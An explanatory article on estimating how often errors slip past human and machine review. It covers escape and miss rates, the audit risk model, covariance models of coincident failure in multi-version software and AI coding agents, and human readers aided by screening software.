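# Estimating the probability that errors pass undetected through human review

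## The basic formula and what its terms mean

People review company accounts, colleagues' code and the findings of medical image-analysis programs to catch errors before they do harm. No reviewer catches everything, so anyone who relies on a review needs some idea of how many errors remain. The usual way to estimate this is to multiply the rate at which errors occur by the rate at which reviewers miss them. If 5% of items contain an error and reviewers miss 20% of errors, then 1% of items contain an undetected error.

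The inputs are easier to get wrong than the multiplication, because they often come from different sources. The error rate might come from one set of records, for example, and the miss rate from a test with other material and other reviewers. Whether the product is meaningful then depends on independence assumptions, which are easy to leave unstated.

### Error rate, miss rate and escape rate

The *error rate*, e, is the share of all items that contain an error before review. The *miss rate*, m, is the share of erroneous items that a reviewer passes. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct items that a reviewer rejects or flags. The *escape rate* is the share of all items that both contain an error and pass review. Only the error rate and the escape rate have the same denominator.

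The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. Writing P for probability and a vertical bar for "given that":

P(error and pass) = P(error) × P(pass | error)

escape rate = e × m

In this form the formula holds without any further assumption, provided that m is the miss rate on the errors the work actually contains. It can fail when m comes from another source. Suppose that item i has probability eᵢ of containing an error, and that the reviewer misses the error, if there is one, with probability mᵢ. The escape rate is then the average of eᵢ × mᵢ over all items, which equals the average error rate times the average miss rate only if eᵢ and mᵢ are uncorrelated across items.

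According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a review of human-error research for people who work with spreadsheets, proofreaders catch about 85% to 95% of misspellings that produce a non-word ("ther" for "there"), but only about 70% of those that produce another real word ("love" for "live"). A miss rate measured on one kind of error can therefore be wrong for another. If a manager tests proofreaders on non-words and finds a miss rate of 10%, she will expect them to miss 50 errors in a text that contains 500. But if the text has already gone through a spellchecker, most of the errors left are real words in the wrong place, and proofreaders who are just as good as they were in the test will miss about 150.

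### A worked example

In a batch of 10,000 items with an error rate of 5%, 500 items are wrong. A reviewer with a miss rate of 20% catches 400 of these and passes 100. If the reviewer's false-alarm rate is 10%, they also wrongly reject 950 of the 9,500 correct items.

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Correct | 8,550 | 950 | 9,500 |
| Total | 8,650 | 1,350 | 10,000 |

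These figures overstate how well a reviewer typically performs. *Thinking is Bad* puts people's accuracy when writing spreadsheet formulas at 95% to 98%, an error rate of 2% to 5%. But individuals inspecting spreadsheets find only 50% to 60% of the errors planted by experimenters, a miss rate of 40% to 50%. In software inspection, groups find 70% to 80% of errors, so the better groups have a miss rate of about 20%.

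How large the remaining risk looks depends on the question. As a share of everything submitted, undetected errors come to 100 in 10,000, or 1.0%. Someone who receives only the accepted items, because the process discards the rejected ones, faces 100 errors in 8,650 items, or about 1.16%. False alarms push this figure up: they remove correct items from the pile and leave the undetected errors where they were. (They also fill the reject pile. Fewer than a third of the 1,350 rejected items contain an error.)

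For a customer who needs a whole batch to be right, an undetected error is much more likely than it is for a single item. In a batch of 50 submitted items, the chance of at least one undetected error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. For 50 accepted items it is about 44%. If one error is enough to spoil a report, release or shipment, a process with a low escape rate per item can still spoil a large share of them.

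The distinction between a share of everything and a share of what passes also matters for automated checks. *TableVision* (2026), a paper on the machine reading of historical tables, includes an arithmetic check on columns of figures. It gives a bound on the probability that a column contains a defect and passes. It then divides this by a lower bound on the probability of passing to get a higher bound on the probability that a column contains a defect given that it has passed. This is the same step as dividing by 8,650 rather than 10,000.

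A miss rate can depend on more than one stage. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the correction of payment errors in the US food-assistance programme. In its main setting, an AI system flags 80% of the errors it is able to detect, and human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flags. Together they correct 64% of detectable errors (0.8 × 0.8) and leave 36% in place. Lowering either rate to 60% reduces the corrected share to 48%, and the simulated results are nearly the same whichever rate falls. In both cases 17 jurisdictions reach their error target through AI-flagged review alone, and 25 or 24 reach it when ordinary review is added. Whatever the two rates are, AI-flagged review misses every error that the AI system cannot detect, and an average over detectable errors leaves these misses out.

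### Three assumptions of independence

Two events are independent when knowing that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Estimates of undetected error can assume independence at three points, and the assumption can fail at one while holding at the others.

Multiplying an average error rate by an average miss rate is valid only if making an error and missing it are independent. A contract clause that reads naturally in two ways may mislead both the person who drafts the summary and the person who checks it. If much of the work is like that, errors are concentrated in the items where the reviewer is most likely to miss them, and more than 100 of the 10,000 items pass undetected. Fewer than 100 do if errors are concentrated in items that look so difficult that the reviewer slows down for them.

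Calculating the escape rate with a second reviewer requires an assumption about how the two reviewers' misses are related. If the second reviewer misses 20% of the errors the first let through, 20 of the 100 remain, and the escape rate falls to 0.2%. If the two have exactly the same blind spots, all 100 remain. Most pairs presumably fall between these extremes, and specialists in human reliability at nuclear power plants have formal rules for deciding where.

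The 39% figure for a batch holds only if undetected errors occur independently across items. In that case, about 79 of the 200 batches of 50 that make up the 10,000 items would contain at least one undetected error. But if someone misread an instruction and spoiled every item in two batches, and the reviewer misread it the same way, all 100 undetected errors would be in those two batches, and the escape rate would still be 1.0%. If each error were in a different batch, 100 batches would contain one. A customer therefore cannot work out from the escape rate alone how often a delivery will contain a mistake.

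### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can have a low miss rate without being good at finding errors, because someone who rejects every item misses nothing. The miss rate depends both on how well the reviewer can tell bad items from good ones and on how suspicious an item has to look before the reviewer rejects it. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s out of work on radar, separates these two factors.

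In the standard model each item arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. For correct items the amounts scatter around a low average, and for erroneous items around a higher one. Both scatters follow bell curves of the same width, and the curves overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, d′. The reviewer rejects any item whose suspicion exceeds a *decision threshold*, c, measured from the average for correct items. If Φ(x) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

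miss rate = Φ(c − d′)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

The reviewer in the worked example, with a 20% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, has a sensitivity of about 2.12 and a threshold of about 1.28. The same person, no better and no worse at telling errors from correct work, can produce very different results by moving the threshold:

| Threshold (c) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Errors passed | Correct items rejected |
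|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.12 | 50% | 1.7% | 250 | 160 |
| 1.28 | 20% | 10% | 100 | 950 |
| 0.48 | 5% | 32% | 25 | about 3,000 |

Going from the middle row to the bottom one catches 75 more errors but wrongly rejects roughly 2,050 more items. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Only a gain in sensitivity, through training, better tools or more time per item, can lower both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at once. Without the false-alarm rate, a reader therefore can't tell from the miss rate whether the reviewer is perceptive or merely strict. Trust in the source of the work may shift the threshold toward accepting more items. This is one possible cause of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output or to overlook what it failed to flag.

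Auditors have their own names for the two mistakes. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, defines the *risk of incorrect acceptance* as the risk that a sample supports an account balance that is materially wrong, and the *risk of incorrect rejection* as the risk that a sample counts against a balance that is not materially wrong. The standard treats incorrect rejection as a problem of efficiency, because the auditor will then do more work and ordinarily reach the right answer. Incorrect acceptance affects whether the audit works, because nothing prompts the auditor to check again.

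That reasoning holds only if a later step reliably clears the false alarms, and many review processes have no such step. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight of AI systems, point out that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies. A reviewer who "corrects" a correct item creates an error. If that happened to one in ten of the 950 wrongly rejected items in the example, review would add 95 errors to the 100 it missed, and the finished work would contain nearly twice as many errors as the escape rate implies.

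### The audit risk model

Auditors have used a product of this kind since the 1970s, and they have argued about it for almost as long. In its usual form the model is:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*Audit risk* is the risk that a misstatement large enough to matter remains undetected after the audit. *Inherent risk* is how susceptible an account is to such a misstatement before any internal controls apply, so it corresponds to the error rate. *Control risk* is the risk that the company's own controls neither prevent nor detect the misstatement. *Detection risk* is the risk that the auditor's procedures also fail to detect it. Control risk and detection risk resemble the miss rates of two successive reviewers, although the item reviewed is a whole account balance, or one claim about it, rather than a single transaction.

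Auditors mostly use the model to work out how much detection risk they can accept, given the audit risk they will tolerate and their assessment of the company. Under PCAOB's *AS 1101*, a higher risk of misstatement calls for a lower detection risk. The appendix to *AS 2315* gives an example that splits detection risk between analytical procedures (checks on whether the overall figures look plausible) and tests of details (checks on individual entries). If the tolerable audit risk is 5%, inherent risk 100%, control risk 50%, and the risk that analytical procedures fail 30%, then the acceptable risk for the tests of details is 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33%. A higher acceptable risk means a smaller sample. If the other factors multiply to less than 5%, the auditor may not need the tests of details at all, so wrongly assuming that the factors are independent can lead the auditor to skip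 these tests.

However, the numbers in that appendix leave out human oversights. PCAOB distinguishes sampling risk, which arises because the auditor looks at only some of the entries, from nonsampling risk, which includes failing to recognise a misstatement in a document the auditor has examined. The appendix treats nonsampling risk as negligible, given adequate quality control. Yet the inspectors in *Thinking is Bad* who missed 40% to 50% of planted spreadsheet errors had looked at every formula. Anyone who applies the audit model to a process in which people read everything therefore has to add a term for nonsampling risk.

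The gap between 1.0% of all items and 1.16% of accepted items also turns up in auditing, where it divided national traditions. Woodhead (1992), in *Audit Risk Modelling*, contrasts the multiplicative planning model of the US and UK with a Canadian model of posterior risk, meaning the risk that remains once the auditor has finished and found nothing. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, compared the two on the same figures. With a 25% prior probability of material error, and risks of 30%, 40% and 25% that internal controls, analytical review and tests of details miss it, the product is 0.75%. Among accounts in which the auditor finds nothing, the risk is 0.75 / (0.75 + 75), or 0.99%. Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, added false alarms of 5% and 10% at the two audit stages, which brought the figure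 to 1.16%. (The match with the worked example above is a coincidence.)

Those differences are small because errors are fairly unlikely to begin with. When Leslie raised the prior probability of error to 75%, the product was 2.25% and the posterior risk was 8.26%. To reduce the posterior risk to 3%, an auditor would need a sample more than twice the size given by the multiplicative model. At the extreme, if a material error is certain to exist, the product is only 3%, but the chance that an account that passes the audit contains an error is 100%.

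### Are the audit risks independent?

Critics also object that the factors are not independent. Prinsloo's 2008 dissertation, *The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches*, lists this among the main criticisms and concludes that auditors should use the model only for planning. In Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000), Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler note that aggressive management can raise both inherent risk and control risk. Executives who push for flattering figures may also weaken the controls that would catch them.

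They also imagine two firms with identical controls, one inherently riskier, and argue that the auditor should assign the riskier firm a higher control risk. This is correct if the riskier firm's misstatements are harder to catch, or if control risk means the probability that at least one misstatement gets through, which rises with the number of misstatements. Otherwise control risk is the same at both firms, because a control that stops half of all misstatements stops half whether there are ten or a thousand.

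Kinney doubted that anyone could estimate the factors separately. He compared the auditor to a worker at an airport's gun checkpoint. The worker might reasonably estimate how often a plane departs with a gun on board, but has no basis for estimating how many passengers would bring guns if there were no checkpoint, having never seen the airport without one. Passengers also decide what to carry partly because they expect the check, so multiplying separate estimates may not be legitimate anyway. Kinney preferred to assess the combined risk directly, which the US standard of the time allowed.

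Defenders of the model have several answers. PCAOB describes its version as "not intended to be a mathematical formula including all factors", which lowers the stakes but leaves the objection standing. The definitions in the same appendix do more. They make the risk for analytical procedures conditional on the misstatement having occurred and got past internal controls, and the risk for tests of details conditional on its having got past analytical procedures too. Probabilities conditional on one another in this way multiply correctly whether or not the events are independent, just as e × m does when m describes the errors actually produced. (PCAOB muddies the point by calling the factors "independent risks" two paragraphs later.)

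Leslie instead proposed that auditors assess inherent risk and preventive controls together, as a single prior probability of error, and keep only detective controls as a separate factor. He also denied that weak controls imply a high inherent risk. A financial institution that holds billions of dollars in securities needs vaults and armed guards, but a maker of two-ton concrete supports can leave its stock in an unfenced yard, and an auditor who marked it down for lacking a fence would be wasting effort.

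The reply through conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, but it requires the auditor to estimate how often a test would miss misstatements that have already slipped past everything else. This is hard to estimate because those misstatements may be the most elusive ones. Some evidence suggests that auditors try to allow for this. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, asked 124 senior auditors and managers to assess eight cases that varied in four inherent risk factors and in the results of control tests. The auditors' assessments of inherent risk and control risk were positively correlated, which Messier and Austen take to show that auditors recognise the dependence and reflect it in their judgments. Journal of Accountancy carried a similar finding from Dusenbury and his colleagues, whose auditors took their earlier risk assessments into account when making later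 ones. But the correlation could be positive even if auditors adjusted much too little or too much, and written cases with no known rate of failure cannot show whether they did.

Standard-setters still multiply the factors. TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, a state accounting society's explanation of the US standard SAS 145, gives the risk of material misstatement as inherent risk times control risk. International standards have moved away from the joint assessment that Kinney wanted. The *First-Time Implementation Guide* from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) lists a separate assessment of inherent risk among the changes in the revised international standard on risk assessment. Auditors now have to account for any dependence between the factors when they estimate each one.

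## Why errors and misses are not independent: the covariance model

An auditor who wants to allow for dependence needs some idea of its source and possible size. Reliability engineers worked out an answer in the 1980s, when they asked whether several programs written to the same specification would fail at the same time. Their mathematics applies equally well to an author and a reviewer, and it starts from the fact that some items are harder than others.

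### The covariance term

As before, the escape rate is the average of e(x) × m(x) over all items, where e(x) is the probability that item x contains an error and m(x) the probability that the reviewer would miss it. To compare this with the product of the two separate averages, write each probability as its average plus a deviation:

e(x) = mean(e) + a(x)

m(x) = mean(m) + b(x)

Multiplying these out gives four terms. The deviations average to zero, so the two terms that contain only one deviation disappear when averaged over all items. What remains is

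escape rate = mean(e) × mean(m) + mean(a × b)

The last term is the covariance of e and m. It is positive if items with an above-average chance of containing an error also tend to have an above-average chance of getting past the reviewer.

Suppose that half the items in the earlier batch of 10,000 are easy and half are hard:

| | Easy half | Hard half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error probability | 2% | 8% | 5% |
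| Miss probability | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Escape probability | 0.2% | 2.4% | 1.3% |

The averages are still 5% and 20%, but 130 errors escape instead of 100. The covariance is 0.3 percentage points. If the reviewer were more careful with the hard items, so that the two miss probabilities changed places, the escape probabilities would be 0.6% and 0.8%, and only 70 errors would escape.

The 20% miss rate is an average over all items, including correct ones. A manager would find this rate by planting errors in randomly chosen items. The miss rate on errors that authors actually make is 26%, because four-fifths of those errors are in the hard half. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of an undetected error is 5% times 26%, or 1.3%. Someone who has only the 20% figure would need to add the covariance term to 5% times 20% to get the same result.

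### Independence given the item and independence overall

Within each half of the table, errors and misses are independent, a property called conditional independence. For a hard item, the expected miss probability is 30%, whoever made the error. But learning that an item drawn from the whole pile contains an error raises the chance that it is hard from 50% to 80%, which raises the expected miss probability from 20% to 26%. An author and a reviewer can therefore fail on the same item more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if they have never met.

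Conditional independence can fail too. If an author attaches a persuasive explanation to a wrong answer, the reviewer may miss an error she would have caught without the explanation. Keeping the author and reviewer apart prevents this, but it doesn't remove the dependence caused by shared difficulty.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the covariance formula to software that AI models both write and check for security flaws. He notes that if a single difficulty drives both probabilities, so that neither falls as difficulty rises, the covariance cannot be negative. For any two items, the harder one has at least as high an error probability and at least as high a miss probability as the other. The difference in error probability multiplied by the difference in miss probability is therefore never negative, and the average of this product over all pairs is twice the covariance.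 The covariance is zero only in special cases, such as when one of the probabilities is the same for every item.

This argument requires the author and the reviewer to find the same items hard. They often do, since an ambiguous instruction can mislead both. But a long column of figures is easy to add incorrectly by hand and easy to check with a spreadsheet, so there is no reason to expect a positive covariance for work of that kind.

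### What the averages alone can establish

Someone who knows only that 5% of items contain an error, and that the reviewer's average miss probability is 20%, can say very little about the escape rate. Suppose the reviewer misses every error in one-fifth of the items and catches every error in the rest. If all the errors are in that fifth, they all escape, and the escape rate is 5%. If they are all elsewhere, none escapes. In general, the escape rate can be no lower than the larger of

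0 and mean(e) + mean(m) − 1

and no higher than the smaller of

mean(e) and mean(m)

The lower limit is above zero only when the two averages add up to more than 100%, because then errors and misses must overlap.

The independence estimate of 1% is near the bottom of the possible range of 0% to 5%. With dependence, the true rate can be at most one percentage point below the estimate but up to four points above it, or five times as high. The largest possible multiple is 1 divided by the larger of the average error rate and the average miss rate, so it grows as reviewers improve. With a 5% error rate and a reviewer who misses only 1% of errors on average, the upper limit falls from 5% to 1%, but the estimate falls to 0.05%, so the true rate can be twenty times the estimate.

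Knowing how much the probabilities vary narrows the range. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. In the table these are 3 and 10 percentage points, so the covariance can be at most 0.3 points, and it reaches that maximum because the two probabilities are perfectly correlated. If an organisation could show that its reviewers' miss probability hardly varies from item to item, it could safely multiply the averages, even if it knew nothing about which items its authors find hard.

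### Programs that fail together

In the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) introduced the idea of varying difficulty to explain the limits of N-version programming. In that technique, several people or teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the computer takes a majority vote among the outputs. Engineers had long used redundant hardware in this way, assuming that components wear out independently. But programs fail because of design mistakes, and different programmers may make the same ones.

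Eckhardt and Lee imagined a population of programmers who might write the program. Let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on input x. If a manager picks two programmers at random, the probability that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use,

P(both fail) = mean(θ²) = mean(θ)² + variance(θ)

A variance cannot be negative, so programs by two independently chosen programmers fail together, on average, at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input (apart from a set that practically never occurs) is equally difficult. Suppose the average program fails on 1% of inputs. If all inputs are equally difficult, two programs fail together on 0.01% of inputs. If instead one-tenth of the inputs each cause 10% of programs to fail and the rest cause no failures, the average is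 still 1%, but two programs fail together on 0.1% of inputs, ten times as often.

The same model shows that on an input where more than half of the programmers fail, a voting panel is more likely to return a wrong result than a single program is. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty is distributed in real software, so they could only work out the consequences of assumed distributions.

Their result applies directly to review if authors and reviewers come from the same pool and if whatever leads someone to make an error would also lead them to miss it. Then e(x) and m(x) are the same function, and the covariance becomes a variance. This is a pessimistic special case, because writing and checking are usually different tasks.

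Littlewood and Miller (1989) developed the more general model, in which a project deliberately has its programs written by different methods. The methods might use different programming languages or different testing techniques. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the probability that two programs both fail is

P(both fail) = mean(θA) × mean(θB) + covariance(θA, θB)

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that inputs that are difficult for one method may be easy for the other, which can make the covariance negative. Suppose programs written by method A fail on 20% of inputs in the first half of the range and on none in the second, while programs written by method B do the reverse. Each fails on 10% of inputs overall. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of inputs, but they never fail together. Littlewood, in *The impact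 of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached the same conclusion for hardware by generalising an earlier model of components whose failure probability varies with their environment.

The theory shows only that doing better than independence is possible. To achieve this, a project would have to know which inputs are hard for each method. For some systems that work as long as any one version works, Littlewood and Miller derived an optimal way to divide the methods among the versions. For systems that need two correct versions out of three, they found no simple rule free of conditions that nobody can verify in practice. Review is closer to the first type, because one reviewer catching an error may be enough if someone then corrects it.

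### The experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to each write a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students knew that the experiment required independent work and were told not to discuss it with one another, but they could consult any reference books.

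Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 accepted programs on one million random inputs and compared all 241 output values with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

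The 27 programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. That fits the shared-difficulty explanation, although the programmers' memories are weaker evidence than the failures themselves.

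The result was controversial among advocates of N-version programming. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of these advocates had made inaccurate statements about the work. A fair reservation is that the programmers were students, most with only a few months' work experience, who all solved the same problem in the same language.

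### Repetitions with coding agents

Two research groups returned to the question in 2026 using AI systems that write code. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original missile specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and Ron and colleagues ran these on a million random inputs.

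To calculate how many coincident failures to expect if the programs failed independently, they used each program's failure rate to work out the probability that none of the 48 fails on a given input, and the probability that exactly one does. The remaining probability is the chance that two or more fail. Over a million inputs, this came to about 115 expected coincident failures. They observed 429, 3.7 times as many.

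Most of the failures came from the same mistake. Two of the specification's conditions require the program to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. These circles differ when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, because the smallest enclosing circle then has the longest side as its diameter and the third point lies inside it. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several competing tools. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages for which Ron and colleagues could calculate a correlation, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

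Voting still reduced the average number of inputs that caused failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for majority votes among three. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. However, the worst program alone failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures by single programs, and almost any two partners would outvote a program like that. Voting gave no protection when two of the three programs had the circle mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

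Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems instead of a single specification, with twelve AI models, five languages and three styles of prompt. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if each program's failures were scattered at random over the tests. About 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

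They analysed the two kinds of test separately because the calculation treats all tests as equally hard. Mixing them would make programs look dependent simply because everyone finds edge cases harder. That would mislead someone trying to find out whether two programs share a peculiar flaw. But an estimate of how often both fail in use should include the effect of varying difficulty, which is what Eckhardt and Lee's variance measures.

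Nogueira and colleagues also found that the average program was fully correct 88% of the time, while a majority vote among five was fully correct 91% of the time. That gain is 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same AI model, the share was 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference to whether programs failed together, and changing the model helped but still left the programs far from independent.

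These percentages do not carry over to everyday programming. Nogueira and colleagues removed problems that most programs solved or most failed, and several of the models they tested were already old by 2026. More importantly for review, both groups studied programs that fail together, whereas a reviewer has to notice a mistake in somebody else's work. The experiments show that writing programs separately does not make their failures independent, even across different tools and languages. They do not measure how closely a reviewer's misses follow an author's errors. Ghanem proposes that AI writers and AI checkers share blind spots, but he presents this as a hypothesis still to be tested across all the roles he considers.

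### The coincident-failure ratio

To make such claims testable, Ghanem defines the *coincident-failure ratio*:

ratio = observed escape rate / (error rate × miss rate on independently planted errors)

The error rate comes from the author's own work, but the miss rate comes from errors someone else planted without considering which mistakes the author tends to make. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. A ratio above 1 means the author's errors escape more often than independence implies, and a ratio below 1 means less often. In the table of easy and hard items, the ratio is 1.3% / 1.0%, or 1.3.

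Since the observed escape rate is the error rate times the miss rate on the author's own errors, the error rate cancels out. The ratio is therefore also

miss rate on the author's own errors / miss rate on independently planted errors

In this form, the ratio describes a particular author and reviewer working on a particular kind of material. The same reviewer may have a ratio near 1 with one author and well above 1 with another. Ghanem recommends calculating it separately for each type of error, because a reviewer could be independent of an author on one type and share the author's blind spots on another.

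A ratio measured in a working process depends heavily on which errors are planted. For the manager who tested her proofreaders on non-words when the remaining mistakes were all real words, the ratio would be 3. That is the right correction for her estimate, but it does not show that authors and proofreaders think alike, because the test may simply have been too easy.

### A reader aided by a machine

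When a machine checks the work first and a person sees its findings, the person's miss probability can depend on what the machine found. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled this for breast-cancer screening. A computer program marks suspicious features on an X-ray, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. Their analysis covers only patients who have cancer, so "failure" always means a miss. The machine fails if it marks none of the features that indicate the cancer, and the reader fails by not recalling the patient. The reader makes the final decision, so the whole system fails whenever the reader does.

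They first considered a *parallel* model based on how the manufacturer intended readers to use the machine. The reader examines the X-ray alone, then looks at the machine's marks and reconsiders. The cancer goes undetected only if both the reader and the machine overlook it. If at least one of them notices it, the reader still has to classify it correctly as a probable cancer. With independence throughout,

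system failure = M × H + C × (1 − M × H)

where M is the probability that the machine overlooks the cancer, H the probability that the reader does, and C the probability that the reader sees the relevant feature but wrongly dismisses it. If M is 10%, H is 20% and C is 10%, the system fails in 11.8% of cases, and nearly all of those failures are errors of classification.

Strigini and colleagues did not expect the machine and the reader to fail independently. They could have kept the parallel model by adding a covariance term to M × H, although they were unsure whether anyone could estimate it. They rejected the model mainly because the steps it describes may not exist. Readers may not separate noticing a feature from judging it, in which case H and C could not be measured. Readers also may not look at the X-ray unaided first, or judge a feature the machine has marked as they would judge one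 they found themselves. If either assumption is wrong, even conditional independence fails, and data on how well readers perform without the machine cannot be used to fill in the missing numbers.

The *sequential* model that they adopted makes no assumption about how the machine influences the reader. It needs only the reader's failure probability in each of two situations:

system failure = P(reader fails | machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(reader fails | machine fails) × P(machine fails)

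They apply this to each class of cases separately and then weight the classes by how common they are. The index t(x) is the difference between the two conditional probabilities for cases of class x:

t(x) = P(reader fails | machine fails) − P(reader fails | machine succeeds)

The failure probability for a class can then be written as

P(reader fails | machine succeeds) + P(machine fails) × t(x)

t(x) is 0 if the reader fails equally often whether the machine is right or wrong, and 1 if the reader is right whenever the machine is right and wrong whenever it is wrong. Researchers who study automation bias often give people wrong machine advice on purpose, which lets them directly measure the probability that the reader fails when the machine is wrong.

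### Improving the machine where it matters

Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with invented figures, which they describe as realistic in their order of magnitude:

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cases in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Machine fails | 7% | 41% |
| Reader fails when machine succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Reader fails when machine fails | 18% | 90% |
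| t(x) | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The system fails on easy cases with probability 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.04, or about 0.143, and on difficult cases with probability 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.50, or 0.605. Weighting these by the mix of cases gives an overall failure probability of 0.235 in the trial and 0.189 in the field. The field figure is lower because the field has fewer difficult cases, not because the machine or the readers improved.

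Suppose the designers can make the machine fail one-tenth as often, but only on one class of cases. Improving it on difficult cases reduces the probability of system failure from 0.189 to 0.171. Improving it on easy cases reduces that probability only to 0.187, even though they make up 90% of the work in the field, because readers do almost as well on easy cases when the machine fails as when it works.

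Even if the machine marked everything it should, readers would still fail at a rate of 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.166, or 16.6%. Unless the readers also change, better software can remove at most 2.3 of the original 18.9 percentage points, and the improvement on difficult cases already removes about 1.8 of those.

In the field, the machine fails on 10.4% of cases on average, and the average of t(x) is 0.086. Multiplying these two averages and adding the result to the floor gives 0.175 instead of 0.189. The difference of 0.014 is the covariance between the machine's failure probability and t(x), which is positive because the machine fails most often on the cases where its failure does the most damage.

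These calculations assume that improving the machine does not change how readers respond to its successes and failures. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers might become less attentive if they noticed that the machine had become more reliable. They add that cancers are so rare in screening, and the machine misses so few of them, that readers may not see enough failures to notice the improvement. Readers may also behave differently in the field than in a trial, because cancers are much rarer in the field.

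A harder problem is that t(x) can be large even when the machine has no influence on the reader. Suppose a class of "difficult" cases contains two equally common subtypes, and that within each subtype the machine and the reader fail independently. On the first, each fails 10% of the time. On the second, the machine fails 70% of the time and the reader 90%. Across the whole class, the reader fails in 80% of the cases where the machine fails and in 30% of the cases where it succeeds, so t(x) is 0.5. Yet a perfect machine would not reduce the reader's failures, because within each subtype the reader does equally well whether or not the machine fails. Strigini and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest treating t(x) as a measure of how far the reader's results agree with the machine's. To show that the machine causes the difference, a researcher would have to vary its output on the same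 cases.

The index also doesn't measure whether the machine is useful. A reader who ignores the machine completely has a t(x) of 0, but might still do worse with it than without it if the marks are distracting.

People may be less willing to take advice from a machine built specifically for cases they find difficult. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) draws on earlier findings that people trust an AI less when it contradicts them on cases about which they feel confident. In the paper's model, a person who is unsure follows the AI's advice with a probability equal to how often the two agree when the person is confident. If the machine disagrees with people on 30% of the cases they feel sure about, they follow its advice on only 70% of the cases where they are unsure. The exact rule is an assumption, but the concern is reasonable. A negative covariance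 between the machine's misses and the reader's does little to reduce undetected errors if the reader no longer follows the machine's advice.

### When multiplying two miss rates is justified

Researchers still multiply the miss rates of people and machines. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) objects to a laboratory-safety benchmark whose creators judged AI models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. It argues that an imperfect AI can still be valuable as a second check. Radpour calculates that if a researcher identifies 80% of hazards and an AI identifies 70%, the probability that both miss a hazard is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%.

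The general point is sound, since a machine that catches only 70% of hazards may well catch some that a person overlooks. The 6% has less support. Radpour states that the errors of an AI adviser or auditor remain largely uncorrelated with lapses of human attention, but he does not measure the correlation. From the two miss rates alone, the probability that both miss a hazard could be anything from 0% to 20%, and at 20% the AI would catch nothing that the researcher had missed.

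People miss some hazards because they get tired or distracted, and others because they don't recognise them. His best argument concerns the first cause, since a machine does not get tired or distracted. If fatigue made researchers equally likely to miss any hazard, the covariance would be zero and multiplying would be correct. But a researcher who learned from textbooks and an AI trained on them might both miss an unusual reaction that those books rarely discuss.

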